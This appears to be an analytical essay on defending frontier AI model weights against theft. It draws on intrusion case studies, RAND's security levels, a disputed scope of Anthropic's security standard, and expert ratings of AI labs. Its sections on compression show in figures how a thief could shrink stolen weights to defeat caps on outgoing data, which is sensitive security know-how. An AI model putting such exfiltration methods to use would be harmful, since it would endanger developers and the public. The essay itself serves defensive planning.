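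SolarWinds sold network management software called Orion. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service first put harmless test code into Orion. The service later added a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to nearly 18,000 customers in its updates. The intruders exploited only a small, valuable subset of these customers. One victim, the security firm FireEye, detected an intrusion in November 2020 and, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, told SolarWinds on 12 December.

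By then the intruders had been in SolarWinds' systems for at least 22 months. SecurityWeek dates the test run to October 2019 and quotes SolarWinds as saying it had found evidence of the intruders for at least nine months before that. The company could not say exactly when or how they had got in. It thought the most likely routes were a zero-day in another company's product, password guessing or deceiving staff, and these call for quite different defences.

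*SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, a blog post on reporting by Wired, says that the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion in late May 2020, six months before FireEye saw signs of the intrusion. The department did not understand what the traffic meant. A list of signs might have helped if it had included "management software contacts an unknown system". But the SolarWinds intruders had to leave their code with thousands of customers, any of whom might have noticed it. Far fewer people would have the chance to notice a technician who helps to copy a file once.

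### The key that Microsoft could not trace

The third case is the best evidence that a victim may never learn how a theft happened. In May 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email accounts using login tokens it had forged with a secret Microsoft key created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

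The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It had paid extra for a detailed log and used it to build its own alert, which had given false alarms before. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, from an insider who stole it at its creation to a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

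Developers could use those three tasks for their own scenarios. The first may be impossible to complete, but the other two don't depend on it. In the contractor scenario, a developer that doesn't know which technician helped the thieves could still test whether a technician can work alone on the machines today and whether anyone would notice.

Several of Microsoft's assumptions had also failed by the time of the intrusion. It had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. It had replaced such keys by hand until that process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business and government email too. A team that started by assuming someone had an old key could have found all these problems without knowing how the key might be stolen.

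A signing key is tiny, so moving it leaves much less trace than moving terabytes of weights. But Microsoft had two advantages that a developer whose weights are stolen lacks. The group could use the key only by connecting to Microsoft's own service, which gave a customer a chance to notice. Microsoft could also cancel the key, after which every attempt to use it revealed the intruders.

Microsoft's own account of the theft also shows that a plausible explanation can lack evidence. In September 2023, Microsoft said the group had most probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash, but it had no evidence that such a file had contained the key. According to the Board, Microsoft realised soon afterwards that its statement was inaccurate but did not correct it until March 2024.

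### Whether premortems improve judgement

Klein says that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. *The premortem*, an online review of the research, notes that participants in the 1989 study behind this figure gave about 30% more reasons, but the study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The review calls the academic literature on premortems "thin".

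There is better evidence that premortems reduce people's confidence in a plan. *The premortem* describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, either alone or together with its advantages. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar effect among 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined the plan's failure lost more confidence than those who imagined its success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident beforehand, which these experiments don't show.

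The most relevant study, from 2016, gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and checked the risks they identified against a real project. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible, and those teams also identified more of the serious problems the real project had missed. These results are encouraging, but the study had only about 20 teams, and an engineering project has no opponent who adapts to the plan.

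A premortem can also shift blame to outside causes. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and meeting health goals. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but participants attributed more of their imagined failures to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They were no more likely to act to improve their results. A security team might likewise write "a state used a zero-day" and stop there. To prevent this, the organiser can ask the team to name, for each imagined theft, at least one decision by the developer that made it easier.

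### What a detailed story does to an estimate

Working out a scenario in detail can also make it seem more likely than it is. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's book, explains that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can imagine it. CIA analysts who examined unlikely outcomes in detail usually took them a little more seriously afterwards. That may be a useful correction for a developer that has never thought about contractors, but the correction could be too large or too small.

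Each detail added to a scenario should lower its estimated probability, because more things have to happen as described. In the chapter's example, a story has three steps, each with a 70% chance, so the whole story has a 34% chance. Adding a fourth 70% step lowers that to 24%. People tend to average the steps instead, so the story still feels about 70% likely, and a plausible extra detail can even make it more convincing.

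Suppose, for illustration, that those four steps are recruiting the technician, copying the weights, getting the copy out and an ally finding out within two years. The chance of theft is then 34%, the chance of the first three steps, because the weights are gone whether or not an ally finds out. A planner who used the 24% chance of all four steps would leave out every theft that no ally discovered within two years. The budget should depend on the chance that any contractor helps to steal the weights in any way, which is a broader event than this story and harder to picture.

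More research into the scenario may not help either. In an experiment that Heuer describes, eight horse-racing experts predicted 40 races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each horse. Their average accuracy stayed the same while their confidence kept rising.

A developer can limit the bias that comes from imagining a specific theft by collecting experts' probability estimates before the scenario session. Afterwards, it can add the contractor's path to its attack tree and check the assumptions that failed in the scenario. People who did not take part in the session are better placed to estimate the new path's probability.

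## Planning for routes that nobody has listed

Expert panels, red teams and scenarios can add routes to a developer's list, but they can't show that the list is complete. RAND assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, especially among the methods that states use. A developer can't rank a route it has never heard of, but it can still prepare for one, because almost every thief has to reach a copy of the weights and get it out.

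### Three kinds of ignorance

| What the defender doesn't know | Example | Who could help |
|---|---|---|
| How often attackers use a known route | Recruiting a technician at a data centre | Investigators and experts |
| A route that some states already know | Differential cryptanalysis in 1980 | A government, a defector or a leak |
| A route that nobody has invented yet | Unknown by definition | Researchers, if they find it first |

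Ranges and minimax regret deal with the first kind but not the other two, because those routes have no row in the planner's table.

*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides surprising extreme events slightly differently, into those unknown to everyone, those known to other people but not to us, and those we have thought of but consider too unlikely to happen. The last group matters here because planners can easily treat an unknown frequency as zero. A planner who doesn't know how often technicians are bribed may leave bribery out of the budget, and a theft by that route will then come as a surprise even though it was on the list.

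A developer can't distinguish a route that only states know from one that nobody has invented. The first is more urgent because someone may be using it now. A government could also warn the developer about it, and *AI Security Priorities* recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI developers.

### How long a method can stay secret

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between its cash machines and its central computer. The result was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became a US national standard in 1977. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of the cipher's designers, explains how the IBM team used its early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis. This method works out a cipher's key from patterns in how it encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known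 way.

The IBM team strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis but, after discussions with the NSA, did not publish its reasons for the design. Publishing them would have revealed the method and weakened the United States' lead in cryptography. Outside researchers published the method around 1990, some 16 years after IBM knew of it.

DES held up well, since breaking it this way would have required the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. Eight such messages were enough to break the first version of FEAL, a cipher that the Japanese company NTT had designed without knowing about the attack. A company choosing between the two ciphers in the 1980s could not have known about this difference. IBM was keeping quiet about DES's resistance to the attack, but many people suspected it was hiding a weakness.

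RAND's appendix of real attacks cites an earlier RAND study in which a typical zero-day stayed secret for five years after an exploit developer found it. The appendix also describes how Chinese hackers obtained one of the NSA's exploits at least four years before anyone discovered that they had it. States can therefore acquire secret routes from one another without defenders knowing. For decades, the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to dozens of governments, so a customer's messages could be read even if it guarded its machine perfectly.

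These examples include only secrets that eventually came out, so they may understate how long states can keep one.

### Defences that don't depend on the route

RAND already advises developers defending against crime syndicates and insiders to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can interact with, and shrinking it removes undiscovered flaws as well as known ones.

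| Measure | What it makes harder | Where it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Finding a poorly guarded file | The copies that remain |
| Fewer people with access | Recruiting or impersonating someone | Intruders who don't need an employee's access |
| Two-person approval | Acting alone | Ways around the approval system |
| Isolation from other networks | Reaching the machines remotely | Visitors and maintenance |
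| Independent layers | Getting in with a single flaw | A weakness that the layers share |
| A cap on outgoing data | Moving the file quickly | Physical removal |
| Decoys | Looking around unnoticed | A thief who knows where the real file is |
| Searches for hidden intruders | Staying for months | A thief who has already left |

Some of these measures, such as limiting access and requiring two people to copy the weights, work much better together. In Nevo's example of fifty employees with access, there was a 64% chance that at least one would steal the weights. If copying required two people, the chance that at least two of the fifty would be dishonest is 26%. With five employees, it is 0.4%. The two would also have to find each other or have the same recruiter. But experts told RAND that some staff, for example in legal or operations, may have emergency access that bypasses the usual checks,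 and two-person approval does little good if it doesn't cover them.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. The layers' independence matters more than their number. Suppose each layer fails against one attempt in ten, and there is also a 1% chance that the attacker has a secret method that defeats every layer at once. With two layers, about 2% of attempts succeed. With four or eight, about 1% succeed, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness. A developer in this position should replace one layer with a very different kind of defence, such as a hardware limit or a guard, before adding more layers of the same kind.

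A decoy can be a file that looks like the weights but that no employee has a reason to open. Opening it sets off an alarm, even if the intruder got in by a method nobody has seen before. Staff can also search for hidden intruders without knowing the method of attack, by comparing a machine's software and settings with a trusted reference copy and investigating every unexplained change. This will miss an intruder who was already there when staff made the copy.

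### What a cap on outgoing data achieves

Because model weights are large, a cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold them gives the defender time. If the file is 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 200 days to get all of it out.

The developer can compare the 200 days needed to copy the weights with the time it takes to find an intruder. Mandiant's median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days. A thief caught after 122 days of copying would have 61% of the file, which is probably worth far less than the whole. The groups behind the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for an average of 393 days, about six months longer than copying the whole file would take. The comparison slightly overstates how much a thief could copy, because dwell time starts when an intruder enters the network, while copying starts only when the thief reaches the weights.

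A cap is also of little use without good monitoring. If staff have a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, the thief has a 13% chance of staying unnoticed for 200 days. That rises to 82% if the daily chance of detection is 0.1%.

The public service is the hardest place to apply a cap, because it has to send answers to customers. Ten pages of text come to about 30 kilobytes, so a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would cover about 330,000 people who each receive ten pages. A service with 100 million such users would send 3 terabytes a day, more than the whole file of weights. RAND's strictest example limits the output of a server on which researchers run their own code to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 20 gigabytes for this model. For the public service, RAND's examples instead restrict the type of output, so that the machine can return only text.

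### When the thief can shrink the file

The 200-day figure assumes that the thief has to move the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) reported that weights can be made much smaller. Companies that compress models for everyday use usually stop at about a quarter of the original size, because the compressed model has to work efficiently straight away. A thief can compress the weights more, accept the extra damage to the model, and repair it later with further training.

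The study measured this on two small models, using a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Original score | Times smaller | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 56.5% | 8 | 55.5% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 56.5% | 14 | 54.9% |
| 1.5 billion weights | 56.5% | 28 | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 70.5% | 5 | 65.5% |
| 7 billion weights | 70.5% | 7 | 61.2% |
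| 7 billion weights | 70.5% | 11 | 48.5% |

The study reports 16-fold compression as its main result, though its figures give about 14-fold. Repairing the smaller model took only about 0.01% as much text as its original training. The larger model lost more, perhaps because it got a twentieth as much repair training.

The study also suggests that 100-fold compression or more may be possible, but this is much less certain. It relies on a model with 70 billion weights that changed surprisingly little when compressed 160-fold, and the researchers did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. A planner could treat 14-fold as a measured figure for a small model and 100-fold as an unconfirmed risk for large ones.

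For the 2-terabyte file, the effect on a thief's time would be as follows.

| Cap | Whole file | 14 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 14 days | 2 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 143 days | 20 days |
| 20 gigabytes a year | 100 years | 7 years | 1 year |

A thief who needs 14 days and faces a 1% daily chance of discovery escapes notice 87% of the time, up from 13%. The 10-gigabyte cap has lost most of its value, while RAND's 1% limit still gives the defender a year even in the worst column. The cap loses less of its value if the developer already stores its weights in compressed form. If the 2 terabytes are already a quarter of the original size, reaching the same overall compression ratio shrinks them only another 3.5 times, and the thief needs 57 days.

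Brown and colleagues made a similar calculation for a model of 1.8 trillion weights, assuming a thief who hides the copy in the service's normal output. Compressing the weights 32-fold cut the time needed to steal them from 118 days to under 4 if the service produced text and images, and from more than 16 years to about six months if it produced only text. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the machines that hold the weights separate from those that generate images, sound and video, so that the machines holding the weights never need a fast connection to the outside.

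The thief has to compress the weights on the developer's own machines, where staff might notice the extra work. The calculation leaves out this advantage for the defender. Trying to make the weights harder to compress helped much less, raising the compressed size by only 3–10%.

Even a perfect cap cannot stop a thief from carrying the weights out of the building. The study excludes this case, but it is how the technician in the earlier scenario could have succeeded. Preventing it calls for guards, an inventory of storage equipment and a ban on personal devices near the machines. Encrypting the stored files also helps, but RAND warns that encryption alone is not enough once an attacker has physical access, because the attacker may be able to install something that captures the key later.

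### Preparing for the day after

A response plan is useful whatever route the thief took. It can specify who may disconnect the machines at night, which records to preserve and which officials to call. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness.

A watermark in the weights could help investigators who later obtain the stolen file. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in one layer of a model, with room to record the copy's origin and date. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and it survived a short period of further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. If it can survive removal attempts, a developer that marked each copy differently could tell which data centre to investigate, even without knowing how the thief got in. The mark would not help if a state stole the file and kept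 it to itself.

### Defending one level higher

A developer can defend against the class of attacker above the one it considers most likely, much as engineers build bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. This allows for secret methods, and for attackers who turn out to be more capable or more interested than the developer thought.

DES shows how a safety margin can work against an unknown attack. Some users encrypted each message three times, which made it much harder to find the key by trying every possibility. According to Coppersmith, this also made differential cryptanalysis far harder, so anyone who took the precaution in 1980 was protected against a method that was still secret. The extra encryption worked against both attacks because both had to get through it. Strengthening one defence doesn't help against an attacker who takes a route around it, so one level higher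 has to mean all the measures at that level, including the extra layers.

Whether the margin is worth its price depends on whose losses count. Suppose a developer mainly expects criminals but thinks there is a 10% chance each year of a serious operation by a state. Moving from level 3 to level 4 would cut that operation's chance of success from 60% to 20%, which lowers the yearly chance of theft by 4 percentage points. That reduction is worth $800,000 a year if we count a $20 million loss to the company, or $40 million a year if we count $1 billion in harm to the public.

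A developer that expects to face top-priority operations by leading states cannot add a margin this way, because the scale stops at level 5. In 2024 RAND judged that even level 5 was not yet possible, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### Sealing the weights in hardware

One device still missing for level 5 is one that can run a model without letting anyone read its weights. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant unit that stores the weights and does all the calculations inside. It would accept questions and return answers but have no command for copying the weights. An intruder with full control of the surrounding network would still have to break into the unit to get them.

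Security teams already keep encryption keys in similar devices, but those do fairly simple calculations, while the new module would need to contain the equivalent of a whole AI chip. Leading firms estimate that protection against tampering by states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away from use.

Confidential computing is closer to ready. It isolates the weights in the memory of ordinary chips while the model runs, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next strategic step. But it relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

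Neither approach prevents distillation, because customers still see the model's answers. The module also requires the developer to trust the manufacturer, as Crypto AG's customers did. The proposal would let outsiders verify that a module is genuine before anyone loads weights into it. This check would expose a counterfeit, but not a weakness that the real manufacturer built in on purpose.

### Where precaution should stop

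Herley's objection that security measures keep accumulating is especially strong here, because there could always be another unlisted route. A developer could keep adding restrictions until its researchers can hardly work. If restrictions take 15 minutes a day from each of 500 researchers, whose time costs $150 an hour, the company loses about $4.3 million over a year of 230 working days.

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They were just as divided about caps on outgoing data. Some considered the caps extremely useful and nearly free, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

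A developer can answer part of the objection by starting with measures that the known routes alone justify. Deleting spare copies, for instance, protects against careless employees and ordinary hackers, so its effect on unlisted routes is an added benefit. RAND also thinks that well-designed interfaces can ease the conflict over access, because they let researchers use the model without being able to copy the file.

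For the remaining measures, the developer can calculate a break-even point. Let u be the yearly chance of theft by an unlisted route, f the share of those thefts that a measure would stop, H the harm from a theft and C the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth buying if u exceeds C/(fH). The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Share stopped | Break-even u, $20 million harm | Break-even u, $1 billion harm |
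|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting spare copies | $20,000 | 30% | 0.3% | 0.007% |
| Capping outgoing data | $500,000 | 30% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Sealed hardware | $10 million | 70% | 71% | 1.4% |

A planner who thinks that u is somewhere between 2% and 5% can make most of these decisions, including when to stop adding precautions, without a better estimate. If only the company's $20 million counts, it should delete the spare copies and stop there. If the public's $1 billion counts, all three measures look worthwhile on their own. But the first two together would stop about half of the thefts, which raises the break-even point for the hardware to 2.9%. That is within the planner's range, so the case for the hardware is no longer clear. If the cap also cost $4.3 million in lost research time, its break-even point would rise from 0.2% to 1.6%, which is still below the range.

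Nobody can measure u or f, which weakens this reply. Past thefts can't supply the values, and a red team can test a cap or a decoy only with methods it knows. An unlisted route might also avoid most of these defences, for example if someone found a way to reconstruct a whole model from its answers.

The experts' disagreement about the most capable states leaves an even larger gap. Going beyond RAND's level 3 measures to stop those states is worth the money only if they could defeat level 3 but not a stronger system. No public evidence shows how much protection, if any, would stop them.

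## Which attackers AI developers plan for

A developer must choose a level of protection without knowing how much would stop a leading state. It can name the attackers it intends to withstand and say openly which ones it doesn't. The wording matters because careful readers can disagree about whether the list includes a particular thief.

### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each of its five security levels by the class of operation that the level should withstand.

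| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Prompt software updates, staff who can recognise deception, no forgotten copies |
| SL2 | A capable professional working alone for weeks (OC2) | Checks on outside code that the company builds into its own |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Interfaces that let staff use the model without copying it, defences against bribery, two independent layers of security |
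| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states (OC4) | Defences against planted employees, armed break-ins and side channels, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those states (OC5) | Isolated networks, sealed hardware, very tight limits on outgoing data, eight layers |

The additions largely follow from RAND's 20% threshold for feasibility. RAND describes a level 4 system as likely to stop the attackers in its row, but it is more cautious about level 5, where it asks only that someone could plausibly make that claim.

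Level 5 also conflicts with selling access to a model. RAND notes that customers expect a model to be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate it. A model that only the developer's staff use would be easier to isolate. Anthropic has such a model, called Model 2, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report. Anthropic rates Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and does not plan to release it. But researchers usually need freer access than customers do, so keeping a model in-house removes only part of the conflict.

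### Why the levels need no attack rates

Each row of the table lists measures for withstanding a particular attacker. Similarly, testers can measure how long a fire door holds without knowing how often buildings catch fire. RAND could therefore define its levels even though experts disagreed sharply about how often attackers use each route.

The missing rate matters when someone has to choose a level. In the earlier example, moving from level 3 to level 4 cut a state operation's chance of success from 60% to 20%. The value of that reduction depends on how likely such an operation is. The figures below are invented and include $1 billion in harm to the public.

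| Chance of a serious state operation in a year | Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | $4 million |
| 10% | 4 points | $40 million |
| 50% | 20 points | $200 million |

If the move costs $30 million a year, it is worth making in the second and third rows but not in the first. A developer that cannot tell which row applies to it needs another basis for the decision. Anthropic based its decision on what a thief could do with its models.

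### Where Anthropic draws the line

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025. It used Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers don't match RAND's. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons. Its security standard specified which attackers it covered, in passages that Habryka later quoted at length on the web forum LessWrong.

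| Attacker | ASL-3 in 2025 | RAND's level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal hackers and terrorist groups | Covered | Covered |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered | Covered up to OC3 |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Covered | Covered up to OC3 |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Excluded | Covered |
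| State programmes that target Anthropic specifically | Excluded | Mostly left to levels 4 and 5 |

Anthropic also excluded about ten non-state groups that it thought had the resources of a state and could build new attacks from zero-days.

Because of the fifth row, a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's level 3. Anthropic called the people in that row "sophisticated" insiders, referring to their access rather than their skill. An engineer who works with the weights every day and takes a bribe would be one.

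Anthropic excluded targeted state programmes because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because they were rare. A state with its own weapons laboratories gains little from a model whose main danger is that it helps beginners. This reasoning is sensible and does not depend on knowing how often states attack, but it assumes that the state keeps the copy to itself and wants it only for weapons.

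The argument has become harder to make as models have improved. Faisal reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that US authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Even so, a model that can find such weaknesses would clearly be useful to an intelligence service.

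Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) kept the exclusion. According to ai.rud.is, the report's appendix on weight security places sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days out of scope, and says that no leading developer, including Anthropic, can currently withstand them. Faisal reports that Anthropic called its security inadequate for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. In 2025 the company had argued that it did not need to stop these attackers; by August 2026 it conceded that it should but could not yet.

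The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, physical login keys, a list of the only programs allowed to run, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Several of these work against attack routes nobody has listed. But Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data has an exception for a machine that holds the weights. Publishing the caveats might help an attacker, so an auditor should review them instead.

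Anthropic also expects the job to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies.
- AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature.
- Better protection against distillation and stricter checks on customers make theft of the weights more attractive by comparison.

The third reason is that attackers can change routes. A developer that succeeds in preventing distillation should expect more people to try to steal the weight file.

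A developer can also change which attackers its policy covers. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 must protect against, and eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The timing doesn't show that the exclusion was wrong. Thezvi argues more generally that developers need some freedom to relax their rules, but that the bar should be much higher when the change responds to a pending event. Anyone checking whether a developer kept a promise also needs to know which version of the policy applied, since Anthropic (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026 alone.

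In 2025 Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended a security level, based on RAND's levels, for each dangerous ability, with more protection for a model that could automate AI research than for one that could help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed kinds of controls, such as access management and layered defences, without tying them to RAND's levels. An auditor can check a list of controls more easily than a claim to withstand crime syndicates, but the public can't learn from the list which attackers the controls are supposed to stop.

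### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights have to be on machines in those companies' data centres. All three also develop their own AI. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of ASL-3, under which it had promised protection against corporate espionage teams. He reasoned that a cloud company's espionage team, with a senior executive's backing, could get almost unlimited physical access to machines that hold Claude's weights.

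Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, but he would not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said instead that the policy did not cover Habryka's scenario because the May update had excluded sophisticated insiders. Clinton later agreed that the update dealt with the complaint.

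The dispute then turned to what "insider" means. Habryka had asked between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in security, and reported that none thought the word included a cloud company's staff. Karnofsky cited a CISA definition that seemed to support a broader reading, and argued that people with authorised access form a natural group, since all of them are hard to defend against and a company has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. Habryka answered that the broad reading would allow Anthropic, without breaking its policy, to send its weights unencrypted to a rival's chief executive in return for a promise not to use them.

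The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", but Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He could not find out why the policy had been worded that way. This leaves the text open to at least three readings.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Does ASL-3 cover theft by a cloud executive? | What compliance depends on |
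|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access | Yes, as corporate espionage | Whether the defences would stop the company that owns the machines |
| Anyone with access to the machines | No | Nothing in this scenario |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Probably, if the executive has no such authority | Whether someone who can reach the machines can copy the weights |

The machines, locks and people are the same in all three rows, but Anthropic might fail in the first and could not in the second. It would probably pass in the third if Karnofsky was right that people who can only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

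The definition also affects how many people the standard excludes. Habryka estimated that the broad reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to the weights. If, for illustration, one person in a thousand would help a thief, the chance that a group includes at least one such person is about 7% for 75 people and about 92% for 2,500.

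Part of the argument was about motive. Karnofsky did not believe that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would support such a theft at the current level of AI. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told Habryka that the theft would be a felony and that Microsoft had far more to lose than to gain. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely, estimating a 6% chance or so that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, but thought the incentives could change. Suppose that 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, that stolen weights made Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught was 10%. The expected gain would be 3% of the share price, so the theft would be worthwhile if getting caught reduced the share price by less than 30%. This calculation leaves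 out the risk of prison, which would weigh heavily on the executives who had to approve the theft.

Habryka's argument is stronger here. Anthropic had conditionally promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, and had not limited the promise to teams that were likely to try. A low chance of attack is a good reason to leave an attacker out when writing the policy, but it doesn't show that the company has kept a promise it already made. Habryka and Karnofsky were much closer on what the policy should cover. Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals and small terrorist groups, and Habryka thought it reasonable not to defend against major US competitors yet, as long as Anthropic said so.

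Karnofsky promised to press for a clearer text, but concluded that such detailed commitments were probably a mistake, because nobody can be confident in advance which measures will matter most. Less detail would avoid some disputes by making the commitments harder to test. A short list of test cases might work better. A developer could say yes or no to whether its standard covers each of these people: a technician at a cloud company, that technician's chief executive, a contractor who labels data and an engineer who resigned last week.

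### What the security reviews found

According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both rated at or just below level 3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that the rating applies to the companies, not to particular models. A company might guard its newest model much better than an older one. The rating also doesn't show which security measures a company lacks. A company that lacks one of level 3's measures is just below the level, but that measure could be the one that would have stopped a thief.

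Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems is fair. Reviewers without access can miss undisclosed defences, though they can just as easily miss flaws. The objection matters most to whether Anthropic reaches level 3. The August report is better evidence than the reviews on whether Anthropic could stop a determined state, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness. OpenAI's rating depends more on the two unnamed people. In the Hacktron intrusion of July 2026, three researchers reached OpenAI's internal code without the resources of a crime syndicate. This offers some support for the rating, but the researchers did not try to reach the weights.

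Two former US officials criticised both companies' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the National Security Council and has studied their security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between the risks the companies describe and what they spend on security. She told the newspaper that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Neuberger and Anthropic's Clinton are both among the experts RAND thanked in its 2024 study, so the scale drew on people from both sides of this argument, but Neuberger's view is not entirely independent of RAND's.

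### What governments could add

Rosen wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. The companies are already hiring people with relevant experience. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. Former officers know how spies work, but they normally lose access to current intelligence when they leave the agency.

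Current intelligence could help a developer estimate the probability of an attack, which conditional levels leave out. In the example above, a developer that believed the yearly chance of a serious state operation was 1% would stay at level 3. If a briefing described two recent attempts against similar companies, the developer might raise its estimate to 50% and decide the $30 million was worth spending. A briefing could also save money by showing that a feared method required equipment no state had managed to get into a commercial data centre.

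Few people could hear such a briefing, and they could not tell their colleagues why the company was replacing its storage equipment. The agency can reduce this problem by giving an instruction without the evidence, such as "do not let this supplier's staff work alone", but the developer then has to trust that the instruction is justified. An agency that helps to design the defences also learns how to get past them, which matters to a developer whose threat model includes its home government.

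Governments could also help with vetting. An employer can check references and criminal records, but an intelligence agency may know that an applicant's former supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service. Vetting would be most useful for insiders who can reach the weights, whom ASL-3 excludes from the attackers it covers. But vetting has a mixed record. US intelligence vets its staff far more thoroughly than any AI company does, and it still employed the Cuban spy Ana Montes. Strict nationality rules would also exclude many researchers whom AI companies want to hire, so a developer would do better to vet a few dozen people closely than thousands lightly.

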